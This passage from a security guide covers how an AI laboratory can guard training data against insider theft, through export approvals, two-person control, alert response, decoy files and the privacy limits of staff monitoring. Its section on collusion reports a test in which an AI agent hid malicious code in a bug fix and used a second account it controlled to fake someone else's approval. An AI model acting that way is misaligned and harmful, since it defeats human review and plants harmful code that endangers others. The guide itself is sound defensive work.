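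The counting period also matters. With an allowance of 1 gigabyte every 30 days, someone could export the whole expert-written set in a little over three years without exceeding it. For data that stays valuable for years, the laboratory needs a running total that never resets, which would also help against copying as slow as Ding's.

If the laboratory shares a monthly allowance of 100 gigabytes for the web corpus and one team exports 90 early in the month, everyone else soon needs approval for small transfers. That seems acceptable, because an approver can clear a legitimate request in a few minutes. For the licensed data, the allowance should follow the publishers' contracts, some of which may forbid exports altogether. The expert-written set has no allowance, but its running total is still useful to approvers.

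### Approving one export, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to send 20 chemistry examples to a collaborator at a university. With a single export service, the process could work like this:

1. **She makes the request.** She selects the 20 files and names the recipient, the purpose, the task in the project tracker and the date by which the recipient will delete them. "Sharing samples" isn't specific enough. "Professor checks the units in 20 questions before we commission more" gives the approver something to judge.
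2. **The service works out the facts for itself.** It lists the files, adds up their sizes (4 megabytes in total) and calculates a hash of each one. It also looks up whether the laboratory has sent anything to this destination before.
3. **The service picks an approver.** It chooses from the dataset's owner and a few deputies who know what the data is worth. It leaves out the engineer herself, anyone who reports to her and anyone who asked her to make the transfer.
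4. **The approver reads the request.** The screen shows the engineer's reason beside the facts from step 2, with a few of the files open to read. It also shows how much of the dataset she has exported in the past year. The approver can refuse, ask a question or cut the number of files.
5. **The approver signs.** The approver confirms the decision with a physical security key, a small device that proves the approver is present. Malware that has only the approver's password can't do this.
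6. **The service sends the files.** It receives a token for those 20 files, sends them to the named recipient and records the result. The approval works once and expires after 24 hours.

The signature in step 5 has to cover the exact transfer:

`approval = Sign(approver's key, H(file hashes, destination, requester, expiry time))`

H is a hash function, as in the log. Before each export, the service recalculates the hash from the files it is about to send. If a single file or one letter of the destination has changed, the signature no longer matches and the service blocks the export.

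Without this check, the engineer could request approval for a folder called "samples" while it contained 20 files, then move all 200,000 files into it before the transfer started. The transfer would export 40 gigabytes under the name of an approver who had agreed to only 4 megabytes.

The laboratory could also require a second approver for some exports it normally allows. For example, if the engineer's recent activity has a high anomaly score, the service could hold her next export of the web corpus until a second person approves it.

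### Approving access and approving an action

Anthropic's two-party control for model weights has several of these features. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says this makes an attacker who has taken over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights.

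Here the second person approves access for a period. During that period, only the company's other controls limit what the employee does. When an approver agrees to let an engineer debug a training run, they can't review a list of files or a destination because neither exists yet.

Google's safe proxies require multi-party authorisation for sensitive commands. This is closer to the export process above, because a colleague approves one exact command. However, somebody has to write the proxy's commands in advance, which is practical for a few common actions but much less so for open-ended debugging.

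The laboratory can require separate approvals when a person requests access to the expert-written set and when she wants to take anything across the boundary. A dishonest engineer then needs a believable reason twice, and a reason for sending the files to an outsider is much harder to believe than a reason for reading them.

The two companies' accounts show that two-person approval is workable, but neither company has published much about its results. Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't include how many requests approvers have refused or how many thefts the system has prevented. Google's estimate of prevented outages covers all of Zero Touch Prod, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a second reviewer.

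Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, had already recommended that no one have permanent access to critical systems and that people ask a coworker for temporary access instead. It described the practice as widespread at major technology companies and feasible for new AI laboratories without large budgets. The laboratory's 400 staff are enough for a rota of approvers.

### The insiders outside Anthropic's standard

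The 2023 post presented multi-party approval partly as a way to reduce insider risk, but Anthropic's formal standard for protecting model weights covers only some insiders. Anthropic set out the limits in a May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The standard covers basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access.

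The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because its definition depends on access, not skill. If the laboratory applied it to the expert-written set, all 40 people who can request the data would be sophisticated insiders, including any who had never stolen data and didn't know how. The standard therefore excludes the departing engineer who copies the set under a valid grant.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a change log that is still included in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to build weapons. Anthropic thought a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It judged that the few employees who might be able to steal weights didn't change the risk significantly.

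This argument doesn't apply to training data, though it may be sound for weapons, because one dishonest employee can cause the full loss by taking the expert-written set to a single competitor. A laboratory that copies Anthropic's controls for its training data should remember that Anthropic never claimed they were sufficient against such a person. The controls would still hinder that person, because a second employee has to approve the access.

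Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope and says that defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had made. It also says that a second employee approves access to weights "and other sensitive resources", but the public version doesn't name those resources, so they may or may not include training data. ai.rud.is reports that the August edition again lists egress limits and two-party approval and still excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in that list without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell whether either egress limits or two-party approval has a known weakness.

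The current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections and recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research: even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

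Anthropic nevertheless plans to do more about insiders. In goals updated on 19 October 2026, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It has also built prototypes of isolated computing environments to learn how much they would slow its work. Full isolation would make most exports impossible by default, but in May the company doubted that it could isolate its networks within one or two years, and the laboratory is unlikely to find it easy either.

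### Recurring exports by pipelines

When the same export runs repeatedly, two people should approve the job's definition once rather than approve each transfer. If a job sends 2 gigabytes of web text to a labelling company each evening, an approver would see 365 nearly identical requests a year and would soon stop reading them.

The definition lists the code version, the dataset, the destination, the schedule, the largest permitted transfer and an end date, such as the end of the supplier's contract. The export service checks each run against the definition. If the cap is 2.5 gigabytes, a 2.3-gigabyte run passes and a 6-gigabyte run waits for review. Any change to the definition needs new approval.

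The approved definition has to include every setting that affects where the data goes. Engineers often keep a destination in a separate configuration file so that they can change it without touching the code. If that file is outside the definition, anyone who can edit it can redirect the nightly transfer. The definition should also name the exact version of each outside library. A job that always installs the latest version could start running malicious code even if its own code hasn't changed, as happened to companies that used LiteLLM.

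Frequent small changes can overload reviewers, a problem Anthropic has had to address in its own code. For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, it requires extra reviews on some changes, names a responsible team for critical files, and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically. To keep work moving, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to code that people have already approved.

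That division of labour could suit export jobs too. A model could confirm that a change only corrects a comment or a log message, while a person decides on any change to the dataset, the destination or the cap. Rule-based software can reliably detect changes to those three fields, so the laboratory doesn't have to rely on the model to judge which changes are minor.

Backups need their own version of this rule. The backup job copies everything every night, so its definition should allow only one destination. The laboratory can encrypt the copies with a key that the backup administrators don't hold, and treat a restore to any new location as an export that needs approval.

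### Collusion and one person with two accounts

Two dishonest people can defeat two-person approval by working together. A third approver makes this harder, but the extra delay is probably worthwhile only for requests such as transferring the complete expert-written set. For ordinary requests, preventing the requester from choosing the approver is more useful. Suppose an outsider has taken over an engineer's account and one of ten approvers' accounts. The outsider could send every request to the captured approver account if requesters chose the approver, but only about one request in ten would go there if the service chose at random.

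The outsider could withdraw the request and resubmit it until it reached the approver they wanted. The service should send any repeated request to the same approver and alert the security team when someone withdraws several requests.

Software can check that two accounts have agreed, but one person or AI agent may control both. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI models that had internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. ai.rud.is describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The agent hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

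That project was open to strangers, and the agent could register any number of accounts. Staff accounts at the laboratory are harder to create, but an administrator can create them. Some staff also have more than one account, and an engineer's AI agents have their own. The export service should look up the person responsible for each account and refuse an approval if the same person is responsible for both the requesting and approving accounts. AI agents shouldn't be able to approve exports. Adding someone to the list of approvers should also take two people, or an administrator could add a spare account and use it to approve their own transfer.

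### Approvals that nobody reads

Inattention is probably a more common problem than collusion. An approver who has seen 200 harmless requests will tend to approve the next one quickly, particularly if it comes from a friend who is waiting. In both the Microsoft and Ding cases, reviewers initially dismissed a correct alert, and an approver would have even less reason to suspect an export request that nobody has flagged.

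A little arithmetic shows what inattention costs, and how a size limit can make up for some of it. Suppose approvers read one request in four carefully. A thief who can take everything in one request faces a 25% chance that someone reads it. If a cap on each request forces the thief to split the data into eight, the chance that someone reads at least one of them is:

`1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%`

The one-in-four figure and the independence of the eight decisions are both assumptions. Even an approver who reads carefully may see nothing wrong with a small request, so the approval screen should show the running total. An eighth request for 5 gigabytes looks ordinary until the approver sees that 35 gigabytes have already left.

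The best way to keep approvers attentive is to ask them for fewer approvals. If the laboratory requires a second person to approve every export, approvers might face 50 requests a day, nearly all for small amounts of web text. They might see only two or three, and have time to open the files, if the rule covers just the expert-written set, the licensed data and unusually large transfers.

The laboratory can also record how long each decision takes, since someone who approves a request three seconds after opening it hasn't looked at the files. Slow approvals encourage workarounds, so a target of one working hour seems reasonable for a team with several approvers. The service can pass the request to a deputy if the first approver doesn't respond.

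It helps to ask approvers a question they can't answer without reading the request, such as which listed file is the most sensitive. Answering would become another habit if the service asked every time, so it could ask on one request in ten.

### Senior requesters

An engineer will find it hard to refuse a request from the head of research, who may decide on her promotion. Excluding the requester's reports from approving removes the most obvious conflict, but people on other teams also find it hard to refuse someone senior. For requests from executives, the service can choose an approver from the security or legal team whose manager is outside the requester's part of the company.

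Approvers also need a way to say no without having to explain their doubts to a superior. The service can offer a button that sends the request to the security team and notifies the requester only that it needs further review.

Exempting the most senior people would be a mistake, because their accounts tend to have the widest access and attract the most attention from outsiders. Anthropic similarly recommends that AI companies' controls on insiders eventually restrict everyone, including the chief executive. That recommendation concerns the misuse of very capable models, but the laboratory can apply the principle to a 40-gigabyte dataset without waiting for such models.

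### Emergencies

People often ask for an emergency exception to two-person approval, and the laboratory should find out which emergencies they mean. If a cloud region is failing, for example, an administrator may have to move the licensed data within an hour. The laboratory can approve that transfer in advance by adding its own backup account in another region to the allowlist. A single administrator can then start the transfer at any hour, and the data stays under the laboratory's control.

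Other urgent requests mostly need an available approver. Two people on call at any time, with two more in reserve, should be enough. If all four are unreachable, the laboratory may let one person export part of the web corpus through an emergency route like the one for access requests, and have someone else review the transfer the next working day.

The expert-written dataset should have no emergency route that lets one person send it to an outsider. It is hard to think of an emergency that would require this, and a later review can't bring the files back. Attackers also often invent deadlines, so a message that the chief executive needs the data before a meeting in 20 minutes is a reason for more care.

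One person should always be able to stop an export without a second approver. If an analyst on the night shift halts a legitimate transfer by mistake, the partner only gets its data a day late.

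## Responding to alerts and testing the controls

Halting a suspicious transfer takes seconds, but finding out whether it was a theft takes much longer, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. The laboratory needs a response that works for both thefts and false alarms, and it has to rehearse that response because real thefts are too rare to learn from.

### Responding to an alert about a person

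Suppose an engineer has a four-hour grant to correct the units in 200 chemistry examples, and an alert reports that her account has read 60,000 files from the expert-written set. The analyst on duty could respond in this order:

1. **Check the stated task.** Her account has read 300 times as many files as she asked for, about 12 gigabytes, so the request doesn't explain the reads.
2. **Contact her.** The analyst phones the number in the personnel records, because an intruder using her account could answer a chat message. "What are you working on?" is a better opening than an accusation.
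3. **Suspend the session.** If she doesn't answer, or her explanation doesn't fit the log, the analyst ends her session and cancels any tokens and signed links she created.
4. **Preserve the records.** Nobody can alter the access log, but other systems may soon overwrite the records from her laptop, her remote workspace and the network. The analyst saves copies of all three.
5. **Establish what left.** The analyst compares the 60,000 files with the export service's records, the workspace's disk and the traffic from her laptop. If every copy is still in the workspace, nothing has left the laboratory.

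When data is already crossing the boundary, the analyst should suspend the session before calling. During a ten-minute phone call, a gigabit connection can transfer the whole expert-written set almost twice.

The analyst should also ask for evidence to support any innocent explanation, since Microsoft and Google each accepted one too easily in the cases described earlier. If the engineer says a script loaded the whole folder by mistake, the analyst can ask her for the script.

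### Responding to an alert about a service account

The same steps apply to software, but the analyst consults different people and records. Suppose the late-stage training run described earlier has read 160 gigabytes instead of its approved 120. The analyst checks the scheduler's records for a restart, then asks the researcher who submitted the job, or the service account's owner, about the extra 40 gigabytes. They may not know, because a thief can use a stolen token without touching either person's account. Reads from a machine that isn't part of the run would be strong evidence of a stolen token.

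To revoke a suspicious job's token, the analyst should first tell the token service to refuse the job any new ones, and then cancel the token it already holds. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the standard method cuts off everyone currently using a role, but not anyone who takes up the role afterwards. It could therefore stop every training job that shares the role, while a thief who controls one of those jobs requests a new token. AWS also lets administrators block a single session, which spares the other jobs.

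On AWS, revoking a role's sessions requires permission to edit the role's policies, and anyone with that permission could also grant access. The laboratory can avoid giving that permission to every night-shift analyst by building a small tool that can only revoke sessions.

The analyst then saves the job's code, settings and local disks before the scheduler clears them. To find out what data left, the analyst looks for transfers to any destination other than model storage.

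### The cost of a wrong decision

An engineer whose access is suspended by mistake for an hour loses little work. Her reputation could suffer much more if colleagues hear that the security team is investigating her, and clearing her the next day may not repair it. She may also be a victim, if an outsider has taken over her account.

Analysts should refer to "activity on account 217" until they know who was responsible, and tell as few people as possible about the alert. A high anomaly score alone shouldn't justify discipline. Once an analyst has cleared an employee, the employee should receive a written explanation, and the closed alert shouldn't count against them later.

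Saving copies of the model frequently makes it cheaper to halt a training run on suspicion. Suppose the cluster costs $2,000 an hour. If the run saves a copy every two hours and takes an hour to restart, a mistaken halt costs at most $6,000. If the run is halfway through its six days and has saved nothing, the same mistake costs $144,000, and an analyst will hesitate. The analyst may also be able to block the job's outgoing connections while it continues to train, although a job that can't reach model storage will eventually have to stop.

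### A hospital trial of email warnings

The best experimental evidence on responding to insiders comes from a hospital. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 medical staff at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system caught each of them opening, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating. The centre emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night they were caught and sent nothing to the other 225.

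| | Warned by email | Not warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average accesses per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Warned staff were 95% less likely to reoffend than unwarned staff. In the unwarned group, 88 repeat accesses (27%) came within ten days of the first access, so a monthly log review would have come too late to prevent many of them. All four repeats in the warned group came between 20 and 70 days after the first access.

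It isn't clear how the centre chose whom to warn. The title calls the trial nonrandomised, but the text says the 219 were "randomly selected". The registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also calls the trial randomised. The paragraph on statistical methods describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from a different study. Careless editing can't explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 40%, but if somebody used their own judgement to pick the recipients, the two groups may have differed from the start.

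Culbertson also had a commercial interest in the result. He was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which HIPAA Journal describes as a healthcare compliance analytics firm, and the registry lists Protenus as the trial's sponsor.

The trial compared staff who received a stern email with staff who heard nothing. The sample email in the registry names the patient, tells the recipient that the privacy office is investigating a potential breach, and asks for answers to its questions within five days. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the unwarned staff may have assumed that nobody had noticed or minded. No group received a late warning, so the trial doesn't measure how much of the effect came from warning staff quickly.

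About 96% of the repeat accesses in the unwarned group were to a record the same employee had already opened. This suggests many of these employees were curious about one person, perhaps a relative or colleague, and kept checking for news. Only 13 repeats in this group involved a different patient, compared with none in the warned group, so the trial provides much less evidence about people who browse widely.

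The trial gives the laboratory good reason to contact curious staff the same day. A researcher who opens the experts' instructions without a work reason may well stop after one message. An email that night may come too late to stop a planned theft, because the thief may need only one successful copy and could have the whole expert-written set long before the email arrives. A warning might even teach a thief which activity to avoid. Service accounts don't read email, but a message to an account's owner could reveal a badly configured job.

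### Staging a theft

The laboratory has to stage thefts to measure its detection rate. It should first create a dummy dataset of 40 gigabytes of worthless text, with the same labels, permissions and monitoring as the expert-written set, so that a mistake during a test exposes nothing valuable.

| Trial | Account | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save 200 files to a laptop during a valid grant | Person | The export service holds the files for a second approver |
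| Open a signed link from home | Person | The storage service refuses the request |
| Read half a gigabyte a day for a month | Person | An alert compares the total with the stated task |
| Use a job's token outside the cluster | Service account | The storage service refuses it and raises an alert |
| Open the dummy set from the web-cleaning job | Service account | The storage service refuses the read and raises an alert |
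| Change the destination of a nightly supplier transfer | Service account | The export service holds the transfer |

Each trial needs written authorisation that names the tester, the accounts, the files and the dates. A coordinator outside the analysts' team holds a copy. The analysts shouldn't know about the trial beforehand, but they should be able to phone the coordinator before they suspend someone's pay or call the police. They also shouldn't dismiss an alert as a test until the coordinator confirms that it is one.

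Even if analysts catch ten out of ten staged thefts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes in a row, the upper limit falls to just under 10%. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real thefts, but a tester who designed the controls will tend to choose thefts that the controls can catch. The laboratory should therefore sometimes let an engineer from another team choose the method of theft.

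### Decoy records

A decoy is a fake record that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. It is used to detect reads by others, unlike the planted reads that the laboratory makes itself to test whether the log is complete. The laboratory could place fake examples among the expert-written set's 200,000 files and give its pipelines a list of the real files, so that no job opens or trains on a decoy. The backup account copies everything, so its scheduled run needs to be exempt from decoy alerts.

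Someone who copies the whole folder will certainly hit a decoy. For someone who takes a random selection, the chance of opening at least one is approximately:

`1 − (1 − share of files opened)^(number of decoys)`

| Number of decoys | Thief opens 2,000 random files | Honest engineer opens 200 random files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Adding decoys catches more thieves but also causes more false alarms from honest people who are browsing. An engineer with a list of 200 examples to correct won't open any decoys. To limit false alarms, decoys work best if ordinary browsing happens in the viewer, which can leave them out.

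A thief who takes over a pipeline can use the list of real files to avoid every decoy, and so can an administrator who knows where the list is. To cover some of these cases, the laboratory can keep a separate decoy bucket that has a tempting name, such as "expert-data-final", and doesn't appear in any job's definition. An intruder exploring with a stolen key might open it.

### Revocation drills

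A revocation drill tests how quickly the laboratory can cut off an account. A volunteer reads the dummy dataset continuously, an analyst revokes the volunteer's access, and both record the time of the last successful read. The team then checks for three common problems: old signed links still work, the volunteer can log in again, or colleagues with the same role have also lost access.

The first drill will probably reveal missing preparation. AWS's procedure for blocking one person relies on a policy that administrators must set up in advance. *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* recommends automating every step that doesn't require the AWS web console. Without a working way to revoke access, the laboratory would have to wait for the temporary credentials to expire. According to AWS, they last an hour by default, but administrators can extend them to up to 12 hours.

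The laboratory should run the same drill on a small training job and then restart the job from its last saved copy, because a team that has never restarted a halted job will be reluctant to halt an expensive one.

### Measuring performance

Four measures cover most of what the laboratory needs to know:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detection | From the first unauthorised read until a person recognises the problem | It leaves out thefts that nobody found |
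| Bytes out before blocking | Data that crossed the boundary before access ended | Compressed files look smaller than their contents |
| Share of reads traced | Reads linked to a named person or reviewed job, divided by all reads | The web corpus can swamp the other datasets |
| False alarms per analyst | Harmless alerts each analyst investigates in a day | Raising the threshold improves it but may miss thefts |

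The laboratory should measure time to detection until a person understands the alert, because it hasn't detected a theft if someone wrongly closes the alert. It should report the longest detection time across its staged thefts as well as the median.

The second measure depends on the first:

`bytes out = transfer rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)`

Suppose a thief finds a route that bypasses the approval step but not the limit of 1 megabyte a second. If detection takes five minutes, deciding to suspend the session takes 20 and revoking access takes five, the thief gets 1.8 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the expert-written set. Halving the detection time would reduce the loss by 150 megabytes, while halving the decision time would reduce it by 600. Giving staff clear authority to suspend a session may therefore reduce the loss more than faster detection software would.

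For each dataset, the laboratory should calculate the percentage of reads it traced. If it traces all 600,000 reads in a pass over the web corpus but can't trace 2,000 reads of expert-written examples, the combined figure is still 99.7%, even though the untraced files could be the best 1% of the training data.

Teams should also measure the time they spend on false alarms. If two analysts share five false alarms a day and each alarm takes 40 minutes, each analyst spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on them. As that time increases, careful investigation is likely to suffer first.

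### Objections to monitoring staff

These controls monitor employees by recording what they read, when and from where. ITPro's *Surge in workplace monitoring prompts new ICO guidelines on employee privacy* reports that 70% of the public told the UK's data protection regulator they would find workplace monitoring intrusive.

Monitoring can also damage trust. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, cite earlier studies that link monitoring to lower trust and worse attitudes to work, and they recommend keeping it to the minimum that regulations require. They also surveyed 303 employees of a Taiwanese hospital and found that staff who thought punishment for breaking privacy rules was certain or severe were more likely to say they would follow them. This is some support for enforcement, but the survey measured intentions,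 not behaviour.

The main European guidance is *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection regulators that advised the EU. The opinion warns that monitoring puts pressure on employees to conform so that software doesn't flag them as anomalies, and that it may discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. The second warning matters to an AI laboratory because a researcher who gathers evidence of a safety problem may look much like a thief in the access log. The laboratory should forbid using that log to identify who made a report.

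The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), seems unlikely to replace the opinion soon. Its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026) lists no new guidelines on workplace monitoring, but includes plans to finish guidelines on "legitimate interest", the legal basis that employers usually need because employees can rarely refuse consent freely. PPC Land's summary of the test says that the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary with no less intrusive alternative, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh the interest. Most organisations in a digest of decided cases failed at the last stage.

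### Notice, narrow scope and limited retention

The opinion requires employers to tell staff that monitoring exists and what it is for. For software that scans outgoing email for leaks, the Working Party also wanted the rules to be "fully transparent to the users". Full transparency has a drawback, because a thief who knows the exact volume threshold can stay below it. The laboratory can publish its export rules with little harm, since knowing that every export of expert-written data needs approval doesn't help anyone get around the requirement. It has more reason to keep statistical thresholds secret, but it should still explain which kinds of activity it scores and who sees the results.

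The Working Party also suggested that such software warn senders before a suspicious email leaves, so that they can cancel it. This would help an engineer who is about to share the wrong folder by mistake, and it wouldn't require an investigation.

Narrowly scoped monitoring covers the datasets, not everything employees do. The Working Party considered it disproportionate to log keystrokes or capture the screens of people working from home. It also wrote that prevention should carry much more weight than detection. This gives the laboratory a legal argument for removing permissions and limiting exports before it builds detailed profiles of its staff. The opinion recommends that a representative group of employees help judge whether monitoring is necessary. In some countries, a works council must approve the policy.

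Limited retention is harder to reconcile with logs that nobody can delete for three years. In an example about inspecting web traffic, the Working Party preferred systems that store nothing unless an incident occurs. That approach wouldn't work for reads of the expert-written set, because a slow theft may not be recognised as an incident until much later. A reasonable compromise is to keep the basic record of each read for three years but delete behavioural scores and laptop records after about 90 days, unless investigators need them. The laboratory should settle these periods with a data protection lawyer before it locks the logs.

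The EU's AI Act may add duties. It treats some AI systems that monitor workers' behaviour as high-risk, and those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give "employee risk profiling" as an example of monitoring behaviour, but exclude systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. A behavioural baseline could fit either description. The laboratory would have a stronger claim to the exclusion if it never used the scores for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

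### Unequal suspicion

Comparing people's activity with a baseline can be unfair even if nobody intends it. A parent who works after the children are asleep has unusual hours, someone who visits family abroad logs in from unusual places, and someone returning from long leave has little recent history. A few publicised prosecutions, such as that of Linwei Ding, are no basis for watching a laboratory's Chinese staff more closely, and analysts who concentrate on one nationality will pay less attention to everyone else.

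The laboratory can leave nationality and other personal characteristics out of the baseline, but hours and locations may still correlate with them. It should compare false alarms across groups, where the law allows it to hold the necessary data. If part-time staff make up 10% of employees and receive 30% of the false alarms, the hours feature probably needs less weight. With 400 staff, some groups will be too small for a reliable comparison, so someone should also read a sample of closed alerts and look for any based on little more than an unusual schedule.
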